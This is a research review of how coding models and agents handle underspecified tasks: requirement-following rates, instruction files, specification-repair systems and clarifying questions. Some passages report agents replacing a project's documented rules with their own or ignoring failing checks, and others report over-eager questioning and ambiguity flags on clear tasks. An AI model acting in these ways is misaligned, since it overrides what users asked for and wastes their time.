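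Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because models follow each one less reliably when there are many. When a prompt contained a single requirement, the models met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Yang, Shi and colleagues then used a search procedure to choose which requirements to state to Llama 3.3. For product descriptions, this raised the share of requirements met from 83.5% to 92.2% and roughly halved the length of the prompt. Newer models may handle long lists better, but it still makes sense to prioritize details the model would otherwise get wrong.

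### Details that an agent could find in the project

A coding agent can sometimes look up what the user left out. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, analysed 100 recorded sessions between users and coding agents. In 56 of them, the first instruction omitted requirements that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, the agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself, and the rest presumably had to come from the user.

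The team built TiGanEval, a benchmark of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, to test whether agents make such inferences. In one example, an online checkout keeps timing out, and the user asks for a module that retries the payment. The project's request logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through and only the response was lost. An agent that simply adds the retry will charge customers twice. The user didn't know the payments had gone through, so they left it out of the request, and a clarifying question might not have revealed it either.

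Each task has five requirements, and the agent succeeds only if it meets all of them. At its first submission, GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded on 64.1% of the tasks with a full specification and 10.9% with the partial instruction. Success rates fell by 53 to 67 percentage points across the eight frontier models tested. The share of individual requirements met fell less steeply, from 88.8% to 48.8% for GPT-5.6-Sol.

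These tasks give agents less complete instructions than ordinary use does. The partial instruction never covers more than two of the five requirements, and in 39% of the tasks it covers none. The drop therefore shows how agents handle very incomplete instructions and is weak evidence of how much worse the results would be for a typical user. But the missing information was always available in the project, so the failures were not due to a lack of access.

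The team examined 100 failed runs, including some by much weaker models. In 25 of them, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own. In another 21, the agent didn't fix a problem that its own check had printed. Agents met 16 to 34 percentage points more of the requirements at the first submission when the prompt told them to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user needed than when it told them to follow the instruction literally.

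Having the agent write a plan before starting work did not raise the success rate for any of the three models tested this way. Kimi-K3's rate fell from 21.9% to 17.2%. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task. A specification that an agent writes before finding the relevant facts could also be incomplete.

### Security and other requirements that nobody mentions

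Zhang and colleagues observe that task descriptions usually leave out requirements for security, speed and style. In one of their tasks, a function has to read a file in YAML, a common format for settings, and check that all the required fields are present. The original code uses `yaml.safe_load`, but the model used `yaml.load`. The two calls return the same data for an ordinary settings file, but in older versions of the library, `yaml.load` could also execute commands hidden in the file, which is a security risk if the file comes from a stranger.

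A test with an ordinary file can't detect this difference. The generated function also uses a variable it never defines, so it would probably have failed anyway, but fixing that error would have left the security problem in place. Violations of unstated demands made up 6.86% of the hallucinations in the study. That figure combines security with performance, style and maintainability, so it doesn't measure how often the models wrote insecure code.

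He and colleagues describe a similar failure with a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The task was to add chunked text processing to Tiktoken, a library that splits text into tokens. Tiktoken's existing function catches errors caused by malformed characters, repairs the text and tries again. The task description asked the agent to preserve this behaviour when the user doesn't use chunks, and the agent did. The description didn't mention repairing text in the new chunking code, and the agent left the repair out there. The program passed all 18 functional tests.

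Reminding a model about security may make its code safer. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* that earlier research found that changes to the prompt can affect the security of generated code. But someone has to think of the risk before they can write the reminder, and a benchmark that only checks whether the code works won't show whether the reminder made it safer.

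### Tests that demand what the task leaves out

Hidden tests can also be stricter than the requirement, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified. Gloaguen and colleagues found the same problem in CTXBENCH, a new benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 Python projects. One test was supposed to check that a command fails when someone tries to evaluate a library, but it also required the error message to contain the words "Can not evaluate a library". The team removed such excessive demands from the tests for 25 of the 138 tasks.

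They also estimated how much agents gain from fuller task descriptions on SWE-bench Lite, an existing benchmark of 300 tasks drawn from real issues. A language model rewrote each description using the original issue and the developers' solution. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 57.0% to 70.8%, and the much smaller Qwen3-30B-Coder's rose from 30.3% to 46.9%. The tests and agents stayed the same, so a substantial share of the original failures seems to have come from descriptions that lacked detail.

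Missing requirements may explain only part of the improvement. The model that rewrote the descriptions had seen the solution, and a precise description can still point towards a particular fix, even though the model's instructions were not to reveal it. Its instructions also required exact error messages where these mattered, which makes the test fairer, but a real user who hasn't solved the problem yet couldn't supply the same details.

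### Whether instruction files supply the missing context

Many developers try to supply missing context with an instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads when it starts work on a project. More than 60,000 open-source projects have one. The file may describe how the code is organised, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow.

Gloaguen and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. Instruction files written by a language model lowered the success rate by an average of 0.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on CTXBENCH. Files written by the projects' developers raised it by 2.4 points on CTXBENCH. None of these differences was statistically significant. The model-written files increased the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%.

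The agents acted on the files. They used the package tool `uv` an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. But the generated files mostly repeated what the agents could find elsewhere. When the team deleted all other documentation from the projects, the generated files improved success by 2.7 points on average.

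CTXBENCH left little for an instruction file to add, because the task descriptions were already detailed and the team had edited the tests to accept different implementations. An instruction file could still help when the request is vague, or when the user cares about conventions that the tests don't check.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found no clear benefit with two newer models either. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of its runs without an instruction file and 55.6% with one, while Codex with GPT-5.5 went from 58.8% to 56.9%. Khatri examined the failures that came closest to passing and attributes them to poor implementation, not missing knowledge. In one, the agent renewed an expired login only after a request had failed, but the tests required it to renew the login in advance. If the task description didn't mention this, the failure could equally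 be due to an unstated requirement. The experiment covered only 17 tasks and, by Khatri's calculation, had a 57% chance of detecting an effect as large as 30 points, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

One file did seem to save time. It included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, and with the file Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7. Such a fact is easy to state but hard to learn from the code. There is less evidence about how to write such a file. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) points out that popular advice, such as keeping it under about 300 lines, did not come from experiments that varied one feature at a time.

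The results look better when researchers also check whether agents follow the project's rules. Dang and colleagues gave agents either a link to the contributor documentation or a local file listing the rules. A study by He and colleagues compared agents with and without the rules that RepoNorm had collected, and the table shows both sets of results.

| Experiment | Tasks with working code | Applicable rules followed |
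|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues, four models with mini-SWE-agent | 81.7% → 81.4% | 55.7% → 64.4% |
| Dang and colleagues, four models with OpenHands | 83.9% → 83.1% | 58.2% → 67.0% |
| He and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.5% → 68.6% | 65.6% → 72.6% |
| He and colleagues, Qwen 3.5 Flash | 44.6% → 52.1% | 63.9% → 68.7% |
| He and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 30.6% → 36.4% | 57.6% → 63.4% |

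Agents followed more of the rules in every row. The gains in working code that He and colleagues observed were not statistically significant, and Dang and colleagues saw almost no change. The positive and negative findings are largely compatible, because a list of rules helps with requirements that functional tests don't measure, such as adding an entry to the project's change log, but doesn't reliably help an agent solve the programming problem.

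Lack of access to the documentation explains part of the remaining trouble. With only a link, agents tried to open it in 28.9% of the runs and retrieved text from it in 12.6%, even though the prompt told them to look. With the local file, they opened it in 91.6% of the runs and still broke about a third of the rules that applied. Compliance also varied widely by type of rule. For agents running in OpenHands, compliance with rules about commits rose from 63.4% to 90.1%, but compliance with rules about AI-assisted contributions, such as disclosing the use of AI, rose only from 20.6% to 30.7%. Human reviewers accepted only 87.2% of a sample of the automatic checks, but errors in the checks are unlikely to account for so large a difference.

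## Having the model restate the task before it writes code

A model can state its understanding of a task before it writes code, even if no user is there to check that understanding. The restatement may be a paraphrase, a list of clauses or an explanation of the examples. The model, or the software around it, can then compare the restatement with the requirement. This can reveal a misreading, but it can't supply a detail that only the user knows.

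### The limit on what a restatement can add

Information theory makes this limit precise. Let W be the behaviour the user wants, R the requirement and S the restatement. The mutual information I(W; R) is the number of bits by which reading R reduces the uncertainty about W, on average. If the model writes S from R alone, a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality gives

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; R).

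In words, the restatement can't contain more information about the user's wishes than the requirement does. Reading the two together doesn't help either, because S depends on W only through R:

I(W; R, S) = I(W; R).

In the earlier example, 60% of users who ask for items "filtered by" a threshold want the items above it. If the model restates the task as "return the items above the threshold", the text becomes clearer, but the uncertainty about what a particular user wants stays at about 0.97 bits, and the program will still be wrong for the other 40%.

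The theorem covers everything the model can work out from the requirement. That includes the results of running programs on the public examples, which are part of the requirement. The theorem no longer applies once the model receives other information, such as the user's answer to a question or a file from the project. A model that memorised a benchmark task in training also has information beyond the requirement.

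The limit doesn't matter when the error is a misreading, because the requirement already contains the answer. In the graph task with the "repeating" connections, an example made the meaning clear, but all 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs contradicted it. A restatement could in principle correct all 20.

### Restating the task without a check

Jia and colleagues tested the simplest version of this approach as a baseline for SpecFix. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B each decided whether a requirement was ambiguous and, if so, rewrote it to fit the most likely interpretation. The same model then wrote code from the new text. Pass@1 fell for all three models on both HumanEval+ and MBPP+, by 1.9 points on average. GPT-4o rewrote 63% of the HumanEval+ tasks and 83% of the MBPP+ tasks, although it scored about 80% with the original text. Many of these rewrites therefore had little room to improve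 the results, and each could drop or distort a detail.

*StoryCoder* (2026) retells each task as a narrative. When the model wrote only one to about four programs per task, the narratives did not beat repeated sampling from the original text. They did better with more attempts, especially on harder contest problems. Perhaps the retelling produces more varied programs, which helps only if there is a way to pick out the correct one.

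Prompts that ask for reasoning before code have produced similar results. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them on six models and six Python benchmarks. Adding "Let's think step by step" lowered mean pass@1 from 54.1% to 52.0%, while giving the models a plan written by GPT-5-mini raised it to 57.6%. GPT-3.5 gained the most from these plans, rising from 46.5% to 55.2%. GPT-5 rose only from 59.8% to 61.1%, and the whole gain came from one benchmark, MHPP, which has 210 problems. On the other five, the plans lowered GPT-5's mean from 60.4% to 59.7%.

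Jin and colleagues say a useful plan C supplies information about the correct code Y beyond what the description X contains, written I(Y; C | X). In the strict sense, a plan computed from X alone supplies none. But it does lay out steps that the model might otherwise get wrong, which would explain why GPT-3.5 gained so much more than GPT-5. A plan also describes how to solve the problem, so these gains don't show that the weaker models had misread the task.

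### Quizzing the model on the task

*Bridging the Gap between User Intent and LLM* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results for restating a task before coding. Its system, REA-Coder, has the model write up to 20 questions about the requirement, such as what the program is for and what the examples mean. The model also writes reference answers, using a few hand-made question-and-answer pairs as a guide. It then answers the questions separately and compares the two sets of answers. Where they differ, REA-Coder adds a clarification to the requirement and keeps the original text.

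If the first program fails a public example, REA-Coder checks the code against the requirement and starts again, for up to ten rounds. The table shows results for the first program and the full process separately, as mean pass@1 over five benchmark settings. Two of these settings use the same 165 contest problems with different tests. "Structured reasoning" refers to SCoT, a method in which the model lays out the program's steps, branches and loops before coding.

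| Model | Plain prompt | Structured reasoning | First program after the quiz | Full REA-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 14.9% | 25.3% | 33.9% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.6% | 50.5% | 58.9% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.9% | 55.8% | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.0% | 67.5% | 74.9% | 80.7% |

Before REA-Coder had run any code, the quiz raised every model's score, by 7 points for GPT-5-mini and 12 for Gemini 3 Flash. This is evidence that restating a task beforehand can help newer models.

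Some of the gain probably comes from hints about the solution, though. One task asks whether a square can be cut into two centrally symmetric parts without touching a marked cell. The model misjudged the smallest case, a 2 × 2 square, and the quiz exposed the error. But the clarified requirement also gave an equivalent condition for the marked cell, which comes close to solving the problem. In another task, the program was too slow because it repeatedly subtracted the same number. The revised requirement recommended the Euclidean algorithm, which is advice about how to write the program and has little to do with what the user wants.

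The plain-prompt scores also depend heavily on the set-up. With the same basic method, GPT-5-mini solved 61.8% of the 165 contest problems in this study and 47.9% in *BeSpec*. That difference is larger than the 7 points it gained from the quiz, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

### Checking an explanation against the examples

Examples with known answers provide a firmer check than the model's own reference answers. *Fixing Large Language Models' Specification Misunderstanding for Better Code Generation* (Tian, Chen and Zhang, 2025) presents µFiX, a system built around this idea. One of the paper's tasks, from HumanEval, is to add up a number's decimal digits and write the sum in binary. The digits of 1000 add up to 1, so the answer is "1". A model that converts 1000 to binary first gets 1111101000, whose digits add up to 6.

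µFiX has the model explain how the input in each example leads to the output. The explanation can end with the right answer even if the logic is wrong, because the model has seen the answer. µFiX therefore hides the expected output and has the model work it out again from the explanation alone. If the result is wrong, the model must correct its explanation before it writes any code.

A correct explanation doesn't guarantee correct code, since the model may not use all of it. If the program fails an example, µFiX has the model summarise the program in prose. This summary is an estimate of the understanding the model used to write the code. The model compares it with the stated explanation to find what was lost, then rewrites the explanation accordingly. In the digits task, the summary mentioned digits, binary and a sum but connected them wrongly, so the new explanation spelled out 1 + 0 +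 0 + 0.

With GPT-3.5, µFiX raised pass@1 from 73.8% to 90.2% on HumanEval and from 16.3% to 35.7% on 300 harder problems from the APPS collection. Without the step that checks and corrects the model's explanation of the task before coding, the scores were 81.1% and 24.3%, so more than half of the gain depended on that step. The process used about 3,400 tokens per problem, compared with 290 for a plain prompt.

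These gains have not carried over well to newer models. When Jia and colleagues ran µFiX on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, changes in pass@1 on HumanEval+ and MBPP+ ranged from −0.5 to +1.1 points. They suggest that these benchmarks leave strong models little room to improve. The evidence from harder problems is mixed. GPT-5-mini gained 5.6 points on average in the *BeSpec* experiments but lost 0.4 points in Li and colleagues' experiments.

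### Recovering the model's understanding from its code

The model's stated understanding of a task may not be the one it used to write the code, so some systems wait until it has written a program and then infer its understanding from that program. Specine, which Tian and Chen (2026) present in *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation*, relies entirely on this approach. It first has the model write a program and, separately, some tests. If the program passes these tests and the public examples, Specine returns it unchanged.

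Otherwise, the model describes what the program does, without looking at the original requirement. The description has seven headings, including inputs, outputs and functional requirements. The model then compares it with the requirement and chooses from ten kinds of addition, such as an explained example, a clearer statement of the purpose or a rule about the output. Specine keeps an addition only if the next program passes more tests, and it repeats this up to ten times.

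In one contest problem, GPT-4o-mini misunderstood the two types of query the program had to handle. Telling the model to align the specification didn't help. The model wrote a correct program after Specine showed it the description recovered from its own code and added an explanation of the queries.

Specine raised GPT-4o-mini's pass@1 on APPS from 33.7% to 56.3%. When Tian and Chen replaced the recovered description with ordinary test results, the score was 52.0%. So the description seems to help, but most of the improvement remains without it.

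If the model understood the task but made a mistake in a loop, a description recovered from its code will include the mistake and look like a misunderstanding. Specine treats any failed test as a sign of misunderstanding, even though only 60% to 73% of the tests the models wrote were correct. The ten kinds of addition also include hints about algorithms and data structures. In a published example, a clearer purpose raised the share of hidden tests passed from 0% to 77.6%, a rule about the input raised it to 80%, and a hint raised it to 100%.

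If its program fails a public example, REA-Coder also hides key phrases in the requirement and has the model fill them in from the program. In one chemistry task, the program had to print the number of bonds between atoms 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 3 and 1. The model had solved the problem but printed the last two numbers in the wrong order. The error showed up when the model tried to recover the hidden phrases from the code.

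Li and colleagues found that removing this check lowered scores more on average than removing the quiz. The difference comes from the two weaker models. Removing either the check or the quiz lowered GPT-5-mini's score by about 4 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by about 3, so checks before and after coding both seem useful.

### Rewriting the requirement to separate two programs

Jia and colleagues suspect that plain rewriting fails because the model would have to predict how a change in wording would change its own code. SpecFix avoids this by starting with what the model's programs do. It samples 20 and groups those that behave alike. If at least one group passes all the public examples, SpecFix chooses the largest such group. If none does, the model repairs a program from the largest group to fit the examples.

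SpecFix then gives the model the chosen program and the rejected ones, with their outputs. It prompts the model to make a small change to the requirement that fits the chosen behaviour and excludes the rest. SpecFix checks the change with a new set of samples and can repeat the process for up to three rounds.

In one task, the program must "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". DeepSeek-V3 swapped the case of only the consonants in 90% of its programs, apparently because the conjunction was missing. SpecFix added "Additionally" between the two operations to make clear that both apply, and every program was then correct. For the graph task, it added that the program should keep only connections that appear exactly once.

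SpecFix rewrote about 24% of the requirements and raised pass@1 by 4.3 points on average across both benchmarks. Of 389 rewrites by the three models, about 126 raised pass@1, 41 lowered it, and the rest made no difference, averaged over three runs.

With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, SpecFix raised pass@1 by 0.9% in relative terms when it was used only to make the programs agree with each other, by 4.2% when used only to make them agree with the examples, and by 6.8% when used for both. This fits the information limit, because agreement among programs only makes the model more consistent, whereas the examples contain information about the intent that the model had not used.

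### How BeSpec handles the erase game

A few public examples can't cover every rule, so BeSpec also predicts how a correct program should behave on other inputs. *BeSpec* illustrates this with an "erase game" adapted from a programming contest. The player starts with a sequence of integers and repeatedly erases an element that is not divisible by i + 1, where i is the element's position. The program must decide whether the player can erase the whole sequence.

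In the sequence [1, 3], the player can't erase the 3 yet because it is in position 2 and is divisible by 3. The player can erase the 1 because it is in position 1 and isn't divisible by 2. The task doesn't specify whether the 3 then moves up to position 1. If it does, as in the contest, the player tests it against 2 and can erase it, so the answer is YES. If it stays in position 2, it is still divisible by 3 and the answer is NO.

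BeSpec first has the model rewrite the task as a list of short clauses. In this case, the clauses describe the sequence, the condition for erasing an element, the operation and the goal. None states whether the positions change, so the restatement has the same gap as the requirement.

The model then predicts properties of a correct program, in this case that the remaining elements get new positions after each deletion. It doesn't have to predict the full answer for every input, which could be as hard as solving the problem. Some predictions cover only the output format, such as that each line must be YES or NO. BeSpec turns the predictions into automatic checks.

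Meanwhile, the model writes up to 20 different programs from the clauses, and BeSpec runs them on inputs such as [1, 3]. Some may output YES and others NO. If an output conflicts with the prediction, the prediction could be wrong, the specification could be incomplete or the program could have a bug, so BeSpec has to determine which.

BeSpec first looks for a public example that settles the prediction. If there isn't one, it uses agreement among the programs that pass all the examples. If that doesn't settle it either, a separate call to a language model compares the two behaviours with the original task, without access to the code or the clauses. BeSpec discards a prediction that the task doesn't support.

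If the prediction is kept, the model decides whether the specification or the program is wrong. BeSpec changes the specification only if the model judges the specification wrong. For the erase game, it adds the clause "after each deletion, the remaining sequence is reindexed from the front", and the new programs agree on [1, 3]. After at most three rounds, BeSpec returns the program that best fits the public examples and the remaining predictions.

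### How much the written specification contributes

The BeSpec team compared its system with nine others on contest problems and APPS. The table shows the most relevant methods' mean pass@1 over six settings and the number of tokens each used per problem with gpt-5-mini. PairCoder is included because it explores different solution plans and repairs the code using test results, without rewriting the specification.

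| Method | qwen3-coder-30b | glm-4.7-flash | gpt-5-mini | Tokens, gpt-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 19.2% | 20.3% | 50.7% | 3,400 |
| Structured reasoning | 27.7% | 21.1% | 49.0% | 6,900 |
| Written specification, no feedback | 28.1% | – | – | – |
| µFiX | 30.9% | 28.7% | 56.3% | 12,800 |
| SpecFix | 31.8% | 30.3% | 61.8% | 225,500 |
| PairCoder | 34.6% | 32.2% | 64.6% | 31,000 |
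| Specine | 35.6% | 34.8% | 63.4% | 33,500 |
| BeSpec | 44.0% | 41.3% | 70.6% | 104,700 |

The third row is the most direct test of writing a specification first. The model wrote BeSpec's structured clauses and then a program based on them, without BeSpec's prediction, checking or repair steps. This scored 9 points higher than a plain prompt but practically the same as structured reasoning. The full loop added another 16 points, which was most of BeSpec's improvement on qwen3-coder-30b.

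The version without feedback also has no pool of programs to choose from, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. When the BeSpec team kept the loop but reduced the pool from 20 programs to two, the mean was 38.8%. The larger pool accounts for about 5 of the 16 points. The other 11 combine the effects of the predictions, the public examples, the repairs and the choice between two programs, and the experiment can't separate them.

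Another comparison used 40 problems per model. The team sampled 20 programs for each problem and chose the one that agreed most often with the majority, without changing the specification. In relative terms, this method scored 24.6% lower than BeSpec with qwen3-coder-30b and 26.9% lower with glm-4.7-flash. With gpt-5-mini, it scored only 4.7% lower, a difference of at most two problems out of 40. For the strongest of the three models, repairing the specification may therefore be little better than sampling many programs and choosing well.

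The results in the gpt-5-mini column also do not support the idea that improving the specification always helps more than improving the code. Structured reasoning did slightly worse than a plain prompt, and PairCoder scored 1.2 points higher than Specine at a similar cost.

BeSpec beat both, but it used about 31 times as many tokens as a plain prompt and took 14 minutes per problem instead of less than a minute. Across the three models, it used 60,300 to 122,100 tokens and took 6 to 19 minutes per problem. That may be acceptable for a difficult function, but it is a lot for routine code.

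The relative gains are also smaller for stronger models. BeSpec scored 23.6% higher than the best competing method with qwen3-coder-30b and 9.3% higher with gpt-5-mini. REA-Coder's lead fell from 38.1% with Qwen3-Coder to 5.4% with GPT-5-mini. Neither study tested a flagship model from 2026, and the gains for those models could well be smaller still.

### Wrong repairs and shared misreadings

A model that misreads a task can also damage a correct specification while trying to repair it. The BeSpec paper compares the specifications before and after repair with the original task in 40 runs for each model.

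| Model | Runs with an improvement | Runs with a wrong repair | False predictions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 18 | 2 | 0 of 88 |
| glm-4.7-flash | 16 | 4 | 23 of 104 |
| qwen3-coder-30b | 21 | 6 | 8 of 83 |

Improvements were much more common than wrong repairs, even for the weakest model. Only one of the 12 runs with a wrong repair contained a prediction the team had found to be false. In the other 11, the model went wrong later, when it diagnosed the problem or rewrote the text, and added a false rule or removed a correct one. Better predictions alone would not have prevented most of these errors.

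In 10 of the 120 runs, all the programs were based on the same misreading, so they agreed with one another but were wrong. A public example exposed the error every time. Everyday requests seldom include an example, so a shared misreading could easily go unnoticed.

The BeSpec team also used gpt-5-mini to classify the remaining failures. It attributed 37 of BeSpec's 1,063 failures to a weak specification, compared with 143 of 1,252 for Specine and 96 of 1,336 for SpecFix. Most of the others involved wrong algorithms, crashes or programs that were too slow. A researcher independently labelled 100 of the failures and matched the model's labels on 80.

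These figures suggest that BeSpec leaves few misreadings uncorrected, but they provide almost no evidence about missing intent. A specification counts as weak only if it omits or misstates something in the original task. If the task left out something the user wanted, a specification with the same gap would not count as weak.

### Why contest problems mostly test misreading

Contest problems suit automatic restatement because, when a model gets one wrong, the problem text usually still contains the information it needed. Problem setters need every competitor to solve the same problem, and the deletion experiments on LiveCodeBench showed that the rest of the text often makes up for a missing constraint.

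Results without public examples support this view. When Tian and Chen withheld the examples from Specine, leaving only the tests the model wrote, GPT-4o-mini's pass@1 on APPS fell from 56.3% to 51.0%, still far above the 33.7% for a plain prompt. Specine still worked without the examples because the rest of the requirement described the task. The text of the duplicates request would not help in this way, because it fits both readings equally well.

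The erase game's specification comes closer to having a real gap. *BeSpec* quotes two of its public examples, [1, 2, 3] and [7, 7], and the answer to both is YES whether or not the positions change. The model therefore has to guess from convention, which is reasonable in a contest.

In other programs, the same guess would be wrong. If a theatre cancels one numbered seat, the remaining seats should keep their numbers. A model that assumed they should be renumbered could add a clear but false clause, write 20 programs that follow it and find that they all agree. But because the assumption is written down, a user can read and correct it before the model writes the program.

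## Whether models notice an unclear task and ask about it

A model can also ask the user for a missing detail. To do this well, it has to notice that the task is unclear, locate the gap, ask a useful question and then use the answer in the program. If a model succeeds at each step 80% of the time, given success at the earlier ones, it completes all four on about 41% of unclear tasks (0.8⁴). Most experiments measure only some of the steps, and a good score on those steps doesn't mean that the resulting programs are correct.

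### Noticing and locating the gap

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, the conference paper on the Orchid benchmark, tested noticing and locating on their own. They showed five models the original and the ambiguous versions of each task and asked whether the text was ambiguous and, if so, why. The models wrote no code. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into four levels:

- unaware, if the model saw no ambiguity
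- detection, if it reported an ambiguity but didn't find the source
- localization, if it picked out the right phrase
- tackling, if it also offered plausible readings or options for clarifying the text

One task asks for a function that shifts the digits of a number "in a direction". GPT-4 pointed out that the direction was missing but suggested no way to settle it, so its answer counted as localization. The team checked 50 of the automatic judgments by hand and agreed with 96% of them.

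The models seem poor at telling ambiguous tasks from the original ones. Claude 3.5 flagged more than 96% of the ambiguous tasks in 11 of 12 comparisons, but its precision, the share of flagged tasks that were ambiguous, was only about 50%. The other models' precision was little better. Each comparison used equal numbers of original and ambiguous tasks, so a model that flagged every task would also have a precision of 50%.

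The published figures also show how often each model flagged the originals. If R is the share of ambiguous tasks it flagged (its recall) and P is its precision, the share of originals it flagged is

F = R(1 − P) / P.

GPT-4 has an R of 78.7% and a P of 55.2% on the lexical versions of the HumanEval tasks, so its F is about 64%. The table gives the HumanEval results averaged over the four types of ambiguity.

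| Model | Flagged the original | Flagged the ambiguous version | Found the right phrase in the ambiguous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 29% | 32% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 82% | 87% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63% | 76% | 53% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 75% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 | 94% | 97% | 62% |

A warning from Claude 3.5 is therefore almost no evidence that a task is ambiguous. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 distinguished the original tasks from the ambiguous versions slightly better on HumanEval, but on BigCodeBench, GPT-4 flagged 88% of the originals as unclear and only 83% of the ambiguous versions.

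Some of these false alarms may be reasonable. Even an "original" task can leave a detail open, such as what to do with an empty list, and a model that points this out counts as wrong. Asking a model whether a text is ambiguous can also lead it to say yes.

The last column combines localization and tackling, since a model that offers the right readings must have found the ambiguous phrase. Yang and colleagues report that localization rarely exceeds 23%, but they count only the answers that stopped at that level. Even when both levels are counted, the four stronger models missed the source of the ambiguity in 38% to 49% of the ambiguous HumanEval tasks. Claude 3.5 flagged 98% of the syntactic variants of BigCodeBench tasks but found the right phrase in only 25%. The newest of these models is from December 2024, and later ones may well do better.

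### Asking when sampled programs disagree

Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, had tried a different way of deciding when to ask questions. Their system has the model write several programs for the same task and runs them on the same inputs. The model writes the first few inputs, and the software makes many more by changing them slightly, such as by adding one to a number or removing an item from a list. If the programs all give the same outputs, ClarifyGPT returns one of them.

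If the programs behave differently, ClarifyGPT groups them by behaviour and shows the model one from each group. The model works out what in the task description could have led to the difference and writes questions for the user. ClarifyGPT then adds the questions and answers to the task description, and the model writes the final program.

Given the task "write a function to sort a list of elements", ClarifyGPT asked only whether to sort in ascending or descending order. GPT-Engineer, which asks questions about every task, asked five, including which programming language the user preferred, although the prompt already contained a line of Python.

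With GPT-4, ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 MBPP tasks as unclear and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten researchers and developers answered them, with three people per task. Pass@1 rose from 71.0% to 80.8% with their answers, and to 78.7% when a language model played the user instead.

Both kinds of user could see the unit tests used to grade the programs, so their answers could include details that an ordinary user would not think to give. The human answers also raised the score from 51.5% to 60.2% on a version of MBPP with about 100 tests per task, so the participants probably did more than repeat the expected outputs. Still, the gains are best read as the effect of asking a user who knows exactly what the tests check.

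The model also needed examples of good questions. Mu and colleagues included three worked examples in each prompt. With simulated answers to its questions, GPT-4's average score over four benchmarks rose from 68.0% to 75.8% with the examples, but only to 68.6% without them.

### How often early models asked without prompting from a system

Wu and Fard (2024), in *HumanEvalComm*, measured how often models ask questions when only the prompt gives them the option. Two engineers turned the HumanEval tasks into 762 unclear versions, which were ambiguous, incomplete, contradictory or a combination of two of these. For example, one task was to add 1 to every element of a list. The ambiguous version said to add "a number", the incomplete version broke off mid-sentence, and the contradictory version had examples that added 2. The prompt told the model to either write code or ask questions.

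Five models, including GPT-3.5, asked questions in only 5% to 38% of cases and otherwise went straight to code. Sometimes they were right not to ask. For instance, the version that adds "a number" still includes an example that turns 1, 2, 3 into 2, 3, 4, which shows that the number is 1. Wu and Fard found it hard to make tasks ambiguous because the examples and function names still revealed the meaning, so they added wrong alternatives to the text, as in "sort the array (descendingly or ascendingly)".

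They also built an agent, Okanagan, that writes a program, looks for questions to ask about the task and the program, and then writes a new program using the answers. With GPT-3.5, it raised the share of responses with questions from 14% to 73%, and pass@1 on the unclear tasks from 31% to 40%. But it also asked questions about the clear originals, where grading required code in the first response, and pass@1 on those tasks fell from 66% to 27%.

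The agent built on DeepSeek Coder asked questions far more often than the model alone (83% versus 31%), but its pass@1 on the unclear tasks was lower (38% versus 46%).

The simulated user in this experiment, played by GPT-3.5, was also unreliable. In a manual check, it supplied the missing information in 33% to 41% of cases where one of the four open models had not asked anything. This inflates those models' scores on the unclear tasks.

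### How ClarifyCodeBench tests a conversation

ClarifyCodeBench, the 2026 benchmark made by deleting details from LiveCodeBench problems, uses a stricter standard for what counts as a good question. Fang and colleagues built it from 419 tasks, of which 199 have one gap, 169 have two and 51 have three. For each gap, annotators wrote one key question and took the answer from the deleted text.

In each round, the model must either ask one question or write the final program. GPT-4o checks three times whether the question matches an annotated one, and the majority result is used. If there is a match, the model receives the annotated answer; otherwise, it is told that there is no ambiguity on that point. The conversation ends when the model writes the program or after six rounds. GPT-4o's matching agreed closely with human labels on a sample, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement).

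The main metric is the turn-discounted key question rate, or TKQR, which gives more credit for key questions that come early. Let n be the number of questions the model asks and K the number of gaps. Let hᵢ be 1 if question i addresses a gap that no earlier question covered, and 0 otherwise. Then

TKQR = [Σ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to n] / [Σ 1 / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to min(n, K)].

The denominator is the highest score possible with that many questions. Suppose a task has two gaps and the model asks an irrelevant question, then a key one. The numerator is 0 + 1/log₂3, or 0.63. The denominator is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the TKQR is 0.63/1.63, or 0.39.

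A high TKQR doesn't show that the model has found everything it needed. If the model asks one key question about this task and stops, both sums in the formula equal 1 and it scores a perfect 1.0, even though the second gap remains. If it instead goes on to look for the second gap and asks an irrelevant question, its score drops to 0.61.

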